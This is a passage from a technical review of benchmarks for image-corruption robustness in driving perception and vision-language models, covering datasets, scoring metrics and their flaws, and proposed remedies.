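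Combining cause and effect gives 12 groups. The 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four for validation, fall into nine of them. The other three groups have no corruption at all:

- Obstruction, such as dirt or droplets on the lens.
- Faults in the system, such as memory errors or a damaged cable.
- Faults over time, such as flicker or dropped frames.

The 15 test corruptions also leave out colour faults, which appear only among the validation corruptions. These omissions matter for driving because a car's lens gets dirty and its cables wear out. They could also hide a weakness, since several augmentation methods that improved ImageNet-C scores made classifiers perform worse when a square covered part of the image.

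Becker and colleagues filled some of these gaps with COCO-Degradation. It combines the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions with 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 that imitate camera and hardware failures, and applies them all to 5,000 COCO photographs. They tested mainly YOLOv10, a fast detector. The hardware failures caused abrupt drops in performance that the older corruptions don't represent well.

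They also measured how strong each severity level is. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and degraded pixels. A PSNR of 20 means a typical pixel is off by 10% of the full range, and a lower PSNR means more damage. At severity 3, ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur has a PSNR of 22.9 and the image-quality version of the same blur has 27.4. At severity 1 the image-quality version doesn't change the picture. "Severity 3" therefore has no fixed meaning from one benchmark to the next.

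Elastic transformation, the local stretching in the digital family, has two further problems. Its PSNR is 12.8 at severity 2 and 18.7 at severity 3, so the nominally stronger level distorts the image less. It also moves objects without moving the annotated boxes, so a detector that locates a shifted pedestrian perfectly can still lose points. Every mPC on COCO-C therefore partly reflects flaws in the benchmark.

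The detectors lost more accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions than on the image-quality distortions at the same severity. Becker's group attributes this to ImageNet-C being built as a stress test, while the image-quality set was built to cover visible differences in quality. Their measurements suggest software faults as another possible reason. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise and colour shift, have the PSNR of an unchanged image at every severity. Another, a linear contrast change, almost destroys the picture at severity 1 and barely alters it at severity 3. The comparison between the two sets therefore needs repeating.

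### Cameras with LiDAR

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, which sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a 3D point cloud. A 3D detector uses the points, the camera images or both to place a 3D box around each object. In 2023, Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for LiDAR and cameras and applied them to the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that they corrupted only the validation data, so detectors train on clean recordings.

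A second sensor can help a car compensate for a corrupted one, but not always. Mud on the camera lens doesn't affect the LiDAR, but heavy rain or snow can degrade both at once, because droplets and flakes scatter the laser pulses and add false points. The detector also has to rely on the right sensor when the two conflict. Training only on clean recordings, in which camera and LiDAR always agree, does little to teach it how.

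Testing whether combining camera and LiDAR makes a detector more robust requires corrupting one sensor at a time and comparing the result with a detector that uses only the other sensor. If the combined detector does worse than a LiDAR-only one when the camera fails, adding the camera has hurt detection in that case. A LiDAR-only benchmark such as Robo3D can't show this. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tests detectors that combine the two sensors, applying camera and LiDAR corruptions to nuScenes at several severities. Averaging across corruptions can still mislead. If camera faults lower a detector's score by 2 points and LiDAR faults lower it by 30, the average loss over equal numbers of each is 16 points, which hides the detector's dependence on its LiDAR.

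LiDAR detectors also need their own defenses against corruption. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained 3D detectors on clean and corrupted point clouds together. Their six corruptions remove, add or randomly shift points, scatter clutter through the scene, and simulate rain and snow. They present the training scenes in order from least to most affected by corruption.

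To rank the scenes, seven existing detectors process both versions of each one, and the researchers match the combined boxes. The score of a scene is

$$u=\Delta^{\mathrm{score}}+\Delta^{\mathrm{box}}+0.5\,\Delta^{\mathrm{miss}}.$$

The first term is the average change in confidence over the matched boxes, the second is their average loss of overlap, and the third is the share of boxes without a match. In an invented scene, the detectors find four cars and two pedestrians in the clean version but miss one of the pedestrians in the corrupted version. Five of the six boxes match, so $\Delta^{\mathrm{miss}}$ is 1/6. If confidence changes by 0.10 on average and overlap falls by 0.15, then $u$ is 0.33. The missed pedestrian contributes only 0.08 of that, less than the changes in confidence do.

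The method raised AP under corruption by an average of 4.03 points across two datasets, two detectors and three object categories. The researchers also narrowed the networks, which cut average processing time by 14.4% and peak memory by 38.0%. This is evidence that a more robust detector need not be slower. However, the gain is measured against the original detectors, so it combines the effects of corrupted training data, the ordering and the new network sizes. Training also included rain, snow and noise, so the gain is little evidence of robustness to unfamiliar faults.

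### Corrupted driving video

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides video instead of single images. The dataset has ten clean clips of about four seconds each, recorded through a windscreen in Michigan on two days in April 2026. Three of the clips were recorded at night. Applying twelve corruptions at five severities produces 600 corrupted clips. The corruptions include fog, rain, snow, blur, noise and compression, as well as glare, low light, wrong exposure and a partly covered lens, so the dataset covers one of the groups that ImageNet-C lacks.

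DRIVE-C has no ground-truth boxes or pixel labels, so it can't be used to compute mAP or mIoU. It also has no LiDAR data. Its built-in task is to estimate a "sensor health" score between 0 and 1 from the video, so that a car could notice that its camera is failing. The ground-truth score is based on the type and severity of the corruption, not on any measured effect on a detector.

A baseline network predicted it poorly, with a correlation of 0.34 over all 610 clips. It did well on underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but the correlation was 0.12 for defocus blur, 0.09 for JPEG compression and −0.16 for sensor noise. Noise is among the most harmful corruptions for segmentation models, so this monitor would miss an important fault. The average score was 0.38 for clean clips and 0.28 for corrupted ones, so it would be hard to set a threshold that raises an alarm for corrupted clips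 but not for clean ones. The clips cover only ten scenes, so these figures are weak evidence about other roads.

### What an average hides

An average score may barely change when a detector misses pedestrians. The mAP on nuScenes-C is an average over ten categories, so if the AP for pedestrians fell from 80 to 40 and the other nine stayed the same, the mAP would fall by only 4 points. KITTI-C results often leave out pedestrians. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), for example, reports KITTI-C results only for cars at KITTI's "moderate" difficulty.

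Missing distant objects may also barely lower a segmentation score. The mIoU gives every category equal weight, but within a category it counts pixels. Suppose one nearby pedestrian covers 20,000 pixels and ten distant ones cover 200 each. A model that outlines the nearby pedestrian perfectly and misses all the distant ones has an intersection over union of 20,000/22,000, or 91%.

Corruption makes this worse because it often harms distant objects most, as fog does. LiDAR has a similar problem, since the number of laser points that hit an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A pedestrian with 400 points at 10 metres has about 16 at 50 metres. A fault that removes half the points leaves 200 on the near pedestrian and 8 on the far one.

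AP also doesn't account for the confidence threshold that a car must use. It depends only on the order of the boxes, so if fog halved the confidence of every box, AP would stay the same. But a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.9 in clear weather would now score 0.45, and a car that reacts only to boxes above 0.5 would not respond.

DetecBench scores small, medium and large objects on COCO separately, which partly distinguishes distant objects from near ones. For driving, it would be more useful to report the share of pedestrians detected at the threshold the car actually uses, broken down by distance and corruption.

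## How do vision-language models handle corrupted images?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. As with a classifier, corrupting the image can make the answer wrong. But the model can also draw on information in the question, so it may give a plausible or even correct answer when nothing in the image is visible. A test of corruption robustness therefore has to establish how much the answer depends on the image.

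### From pixels to an answer

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-part design that most open models use. An image encoder, usually a pretrained network such as CLIP or SigLIP, computes an embedding for each patch of the picture. A small network called the projector converts each embedding into a visual token, which has the same format as the pieces of text that a language model processes. The language model takes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece. In one common version of LLaVA-1.5, a research model, the encoder divides images 336 pixels wide into 14-pixel patches, so every image becomes 24 × 24, or 576, visual tokens.

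Shrinking a large photograph to the encoder's input size averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces some of the noise but also erases small print. If corruption changes the encoder's features, it also changes the visual tokens, which are the language model's only visual input.

The language model can also mask the effect of corruption on the visual tokens. Developers usually freeze the encoder and train the projector and language model to predict the answer text. This training doesn't directly reward accurate visual tokens, so if the wording of a question often gives away the answer, the model can learn to rely on the wording.

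### Accuracy under 40 corruptions

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLLM-IC, which combines 40 types of corruption with 34 narrow abilities, grouped into five broader ones such as spatial perception and logical reasoning. The paper's supplement gives accuracy for 11 models on a smaller version with 50 questions per ability. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five of these models.

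| Model | Clean | All corruptions | Blur | Noise | Geometric changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 66.6 | 62.7 | 58.1 | 60.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL (7B) | 73.1 | 67.2 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 78.7 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 63.9 |

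The average loss of about 5 points isn't comparable to the 37 points that a ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-C, because these questions offer a few possible answers instead of 1,000 categories and many of the 40 corruptions are mild. Blur does the most harm, followed by compression and changes to texture. GPT-4o scores almost 4 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but 4.5 points lower on blurred ones.

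Under corruption, the models scored lowest on spatial perception (53.0% on average) and reasoning that needs outside knowledge (53.6%), and highest on judging the overall scene (69.4%). The supplement does not give scores on clean images for each ability, so a low score may only mean that the questions are hard. On its sensitivity measure for DeepSeek-VL, blur harmed the recognition of objects and their parts more than spatial perception, even though spatial perception had the lowest average score.

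Qiu and colleagues also compared synthetic motion blur with real blur, using 4,913 pairs of sharp and blurred photographs. The Fréchet inception distance from the photographs with real blur was 22.9 for the sharp photographs and 15.9 for those with synthetic blur. They call the synthetic blur a faithful approximation, but its distance from real blur is only about 30% lower than that of the sharp photographs.

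### Distortions from the lens to the network

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *R-Bench*, sort 33 corruptions by where they arise on the way from the scene to the model:

1. The environment, such as darkness or a moving subject.
2. The camera, such as a blocked or shaking lens.
3. The conversion of light into digital values, which adds noise.
4. Compression.
5. Transmission, which can lose or swap blocks of the picture.
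6. Decoding, which can shift brightness and colour.
7. Enhancement software, which can oversharpen or smear.

The benchmark uses photographs of real degradation for the first two steps. A wheeled robot took a good picture of each scene and then, as quickly as possible, a second one with the fault present. The benchmark has 1,485 questions, split equally among multiple choice, short answers and captions, and each question has a clean and a distorted image. Another language model helps grade the answers from 0 to 1.

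Li and colleagues use two scores. Absolute robustness is the ordinary score on distorted images. Relative robustness also requires a good answer on the clean image $I_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$R_r=\mathrm{Score}\big(y,M(I_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\cdot\mathrm{Score}\big(M(I_{\mathrm{ref}}),M(I_{\mathrm{dis}})\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $M$ is the model and $I_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is the distorted image. The first factor removes the credit that a consistently wrong model would otherwise get for consistency.

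On multiple-choice questions each factor is 0 or 1, so $R_r$ is the share of questions the model gets right on both images. Subtracting it from the absolute score gives the share the model gets right only on the distorted image. For GPT-4o, the best of the 20 models, this share is about 7% at the mildest strength (0.818 − 0.747) and 12% at the harshest (0.739 − 0.616). So about one in six of its correct answers at the harshest strength were to questions it got wrong on the clean image. Some of these are probably lucky guesses. MiniCPM, an open model with many such answers, ranks 8th by absolute robustness and 17th by relative robustness.

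The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Five people took part, and the human baseline averages three scores after dropping the highest and lowest. People scored 0.909 on multiple choice. The paper reports 0.735 for GPT-4o in one place, but the scores it lists for the three corruption strengths average 0.777. GPT-4o did better than people on short answers, scoring 0.712 against 0.678. People's overall score hardly changed between the mildest strength (0.671) and the harshest (0.672), although Li and colleagues define the harshest as severe enough to mislead a person.

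They conclude that models struggle most with faults in the environment and the camera, perhaps because training data contains fewer of them. GPT-4o scores lowest on those two steps, but so do people. The gap between GPT-4o and people is 3 points for camera faults and 9 for decoding errors, so some of the low scores probably come from harder pictures. However, the gap is almost 10 points for real darkness, glare, obstruction and shake, which the benchmark groups together.

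### Driving questions with the image removed

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether answers depend on the image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames from driving recordings. The questions cover perception (how an object is moving), prediction (what it will do next), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (how the car will steer and how fast it will go). Twelve models answered when given clean images, images with one of 15 corruptions, such as rain, a blocked lens or a crashed camera, and completely black images.

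Corrupting the images barely changed GPT-4o's perception score. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored 35.4 with clean images, 35.3 with corrupted ones and 36.5 with black ones. People's scores fell from 47.7 to 38.3 when the images were corrupted, so the corruptions did remove useful information.

The grader also gives credit for good explanations, which a model can write without seeing the image. The next table therefore shows only accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in per cent.

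| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| People | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |

Random guessing would score about 33% on perception and 25% on behaviour. Without an image, GPT-4o still scores well above chance on perception. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the frame, and Xie and colleagues show that the smaller Qwen2-VL's answers without an image follow those clues. For instance, an object at the edge of a side camera's frame is more likely to be travelling in some directions than in others.

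The results differ by model. The larger Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 lose between 20 and 37 points on perception when the image is black, so they do use the image. The behaviour columns provide little evidence about robustness, because GPT-4o is at chance even on clean images and corruption can't be expected to lower its score further.

Xie and colleagues trace part of the problem to the data. In DriveLM, the dataset they started from, 78.6% of the answers to the behaviour questions were "going straight", so a model that always chose it would score well. They rebalanced the answers and removed questions that can't be answered from a single frame. They also favoured questions that GPT-4o could interpret, which may bias the benchmark slightly towards that model.

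They also criticise the usual metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L, which come from translation and summarisation and count words shared with a reference answer. An answer that says "cyclist" where the reference says "pedestrian" can still score well if most of the other words match. DriveLM's own model, which was fine-tuned on answers in the expected format, scored misleadingly well on these metrics. Grading by a language model separated the models better, but the grades depended on whether the grader received a detailed rubric, the question and a description of the driving scene.

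Another experiment tested whether the models could recognize that an image was degraded. When the question didn't mention the corruption, they usually answered as if the image were clear. When it did, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points on dark images and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average, largely because the models began to reply that they couldn't tell. The scoring counts these replies as failures, though they are often the better answer for a self-driving car.

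### Reading text and recognising scenes

Severe corruption does far more damage when the answer depends on fine detail. Parikh and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruption families at severity 5 to standard tests. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model before any remedy was applied.

| Test | What it asks | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
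| VQAv2 | General questions about photographs | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 87.2 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 77.5 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 82.3 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 68.6 | 47.0 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 83.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 45.2 |

The five scores on clean images are within 6 points of each other, but under blur the model keeps 80% of its score on general questions and only 24% on OCRBench. A letter's strokes may be a few pixels wide, so a blur that leaves a bus recognisable can make its route number illegible. Weather corruptions harm reading much less, probably because fog and snow lower contrast or cover parts of the picture without smearing every edge.

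A good average on general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a blurred receipt. The comparison also exaggerates the difference in visual ability, because a model can often guess that a banana is yellow without seeing the image but can't guess a serial number. Parikh and colleagues didn't test the models without images, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

### Choosing a score

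Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, build the missing-image test into the score. They call the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy with no image the visual gain, and divide each loss by it:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{no\ image}}}\times100\%.$$

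The harm from a corruption can be measured as a share of the visual gain, which is how much a model's accuracy rises when it is given the images. At 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted images than with none. On MMBench, a test of general visual questions, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scores 90.2% with images and 42.0% without. The most harmful of the mild corruptions lowers its score by 8.3 points, or 17% of the visual gain. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level problems, the worst mild corruption lowers Gemma 3's score by a similar 9.0 points, but that is 83% of its visual gain, which is only 10.8 points.

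*ChEF* (2023), an earlier evaluation framework, subtracts the accuracy of random guessing instead. This is simpler, but chance accuracy can be a poor estimate of a model's accuracy without the image. On DriveBench's perception questions, chance is 33%, but GPT-4o scores 59.5% on black images. Its visual gain there is slightly negative, so RCE would be meaningless for it, and no other score on those questions could measure its corruption robustness either.

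Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models under 133 settings. Strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and local stretching. In MLLM-IC, geometric changes were almost harmless, but that category includes only changes applied uniformly to the whole picture. Local stretching would probably fall under its separate category of shape changes, which caused a loss of 5.7 points. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL lost an average of 3.9% of its visual gain with 4 billion parameters, 5.2% with 8 billion and 3.5% with 30 billion.

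Turning the image upside down hurt the models' performance more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at their strongest. A flip can change the correct answer to a question about which object is above another, so this result isn't purely a failure of the models.

The finding on glass blur also shows a flaw in MLLM-IC's sensitivity measure, which is the drop in score from severity 1 to severity 5. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean images, 82% at severity 1 and 80% at severity 5. The measured drop is 2 points, although the corruption lowered the score by 10. The measure therefore makes models look robust to corruptions that do most of their damage at severity 1.

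Some models score higher on corrupted images. Averaged over all 133 corruption settings, the smallest Qwen3-VL was about half a point more accurate on MMMU-Pro than with clean images. That is fewer than three extra correct answers out of 532 questions, and even clean images raised its accuracy by only 7.1 points. In R-Bench, the model ShareGPT4V scored 0.623 on short-answer questions at the mildest corruption strength and 0.647 at the harshest. Li and colleagues suggest that corruption may sometimes help a model extract features. Chance seems more likely, since each strength has only about 165 short-answer questions and the questions differ between strengths.

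As with classifiers, accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) look at the probability a model gives each option. A model may keep its answer while that answer's probability falls, or gain accuracy through unstable changes from wrong to right. Their benchmark, BENCH-C, covers 19 corruptions at five severities, separates questions the model got right on the clean image from those it got wrong, and tracks whether a change persists as severity grows. Their score combines whether confidence matches correctness with whether uncertainty moves in the appropriate direction. They chose questions whose answers respond to corruption, so failures are easier to study but the failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

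None of these benchmarks tests the largest commercial models of 2026. Saxena and colleagues cover only open models, with up to 30 billion parameters, and the commercial models in MLLM-IC are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Remedies

Parikh and colleagues corrupt the visual tokens instead of the image. During training they blend about 10% of a picture's tokens with random noise and replace another 2% with a blank placeholder. A noisy token becomes

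$$\tilde{\mathbf z}=(1-\tau)\,\mathbf z+\tau\,\boldsymbol\epsilon,$$

where $\mathbf z$ is the original token, $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is the noise and $\tau$ is at most 0.15. Noise goes mainly to the important patches and blanks to the unimportant ones. A small extra network then has to recover the encoder's clean features from the middle layers of the language model. This gives the direct reward for accurate visual information that ordinary training lacks. Developers remove the extra network afterwards, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

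This latent denoising improved Qwen2.5-VL on all ten percentage-scored tests, on both clean and corrupted images. Across those tests and the four corruption families, severity 5 corruption lowered the ordinary model's average score from 75.9% to 56.0% and the denoised model's from 77.7% to 59.0%. Denoising reduced the drop from 19.9 points to 18.7, and more than half of its 3-point gain on corrupted images also appeared on clean ones. Reading remained poor, with the OCRBench score under blur rising from 19.9 to 22.3.

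Two other methods make the model deal with the degradation before it answers. *Robust-R1* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to reason about how the image is degraded. Its overall R-Bench score rose from 0.485 to 0.502, with a larger gain on multiple-choice questions about the most degraded images (0.573 to 0.610). A version without the reasoning step scored 0.447, below the original model, so fine-tuning for degraded images doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Robust-U1* (2026) instead restores a clean image and answers from that. It reports the best overall R-Bench score among the models it compares, with a lead that grows with severity. Restoration can also add false detail. In the paper's example, another model produced a wrong image when it tried to restore a picture of a vehicle.

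The most familiar remedy is to train on corrupted images, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *VisMoDAI* that corrupting a whole training set indiscriminately can lower performance. Their software helps developers find the kinds of image on which a captioning model fails, so that they can add corrupted copies of those images to the training set.

*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (Ryan, Ip and colleagues, 2026) changes the text instead. Before training, the model writes captions for some of the images, and these captions become part of the training text. Facts that only the picture contained now appear in both places, which should teach the model to use either source when the other is damaged. The paper reports up to 38.3% fewer errors caused by the image and 16.8% better consistency. This approach is in some tension with DriveBench, where the models' reliance on text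 was the problem. A caption helps only if it describes the actual picture, and a driving question doesn't.

In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and He (2026) correct a model's answers without retraining it. They divide corruptions into those that damage shape and those that damage texture, and contrast the model's outputs on specially altered views of the image. They report consistent gains across several models and benchmarks.

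The evidence for giving vision-language models a more robust image encoder comes from tests on adversarial attacks rather than common corruptions. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, gave LLaVA encoders trained on adversarial images at web scale. Under strong attacks, accuracy on visual questions was 11.7% higher on average than with earlier robust encoders. Adversarially training a model with an ordinary encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images. The gains from robust encoders may not carry over to noise or fog, since adversarial training made a ResNet-50 less accurate on ImageNet-C.
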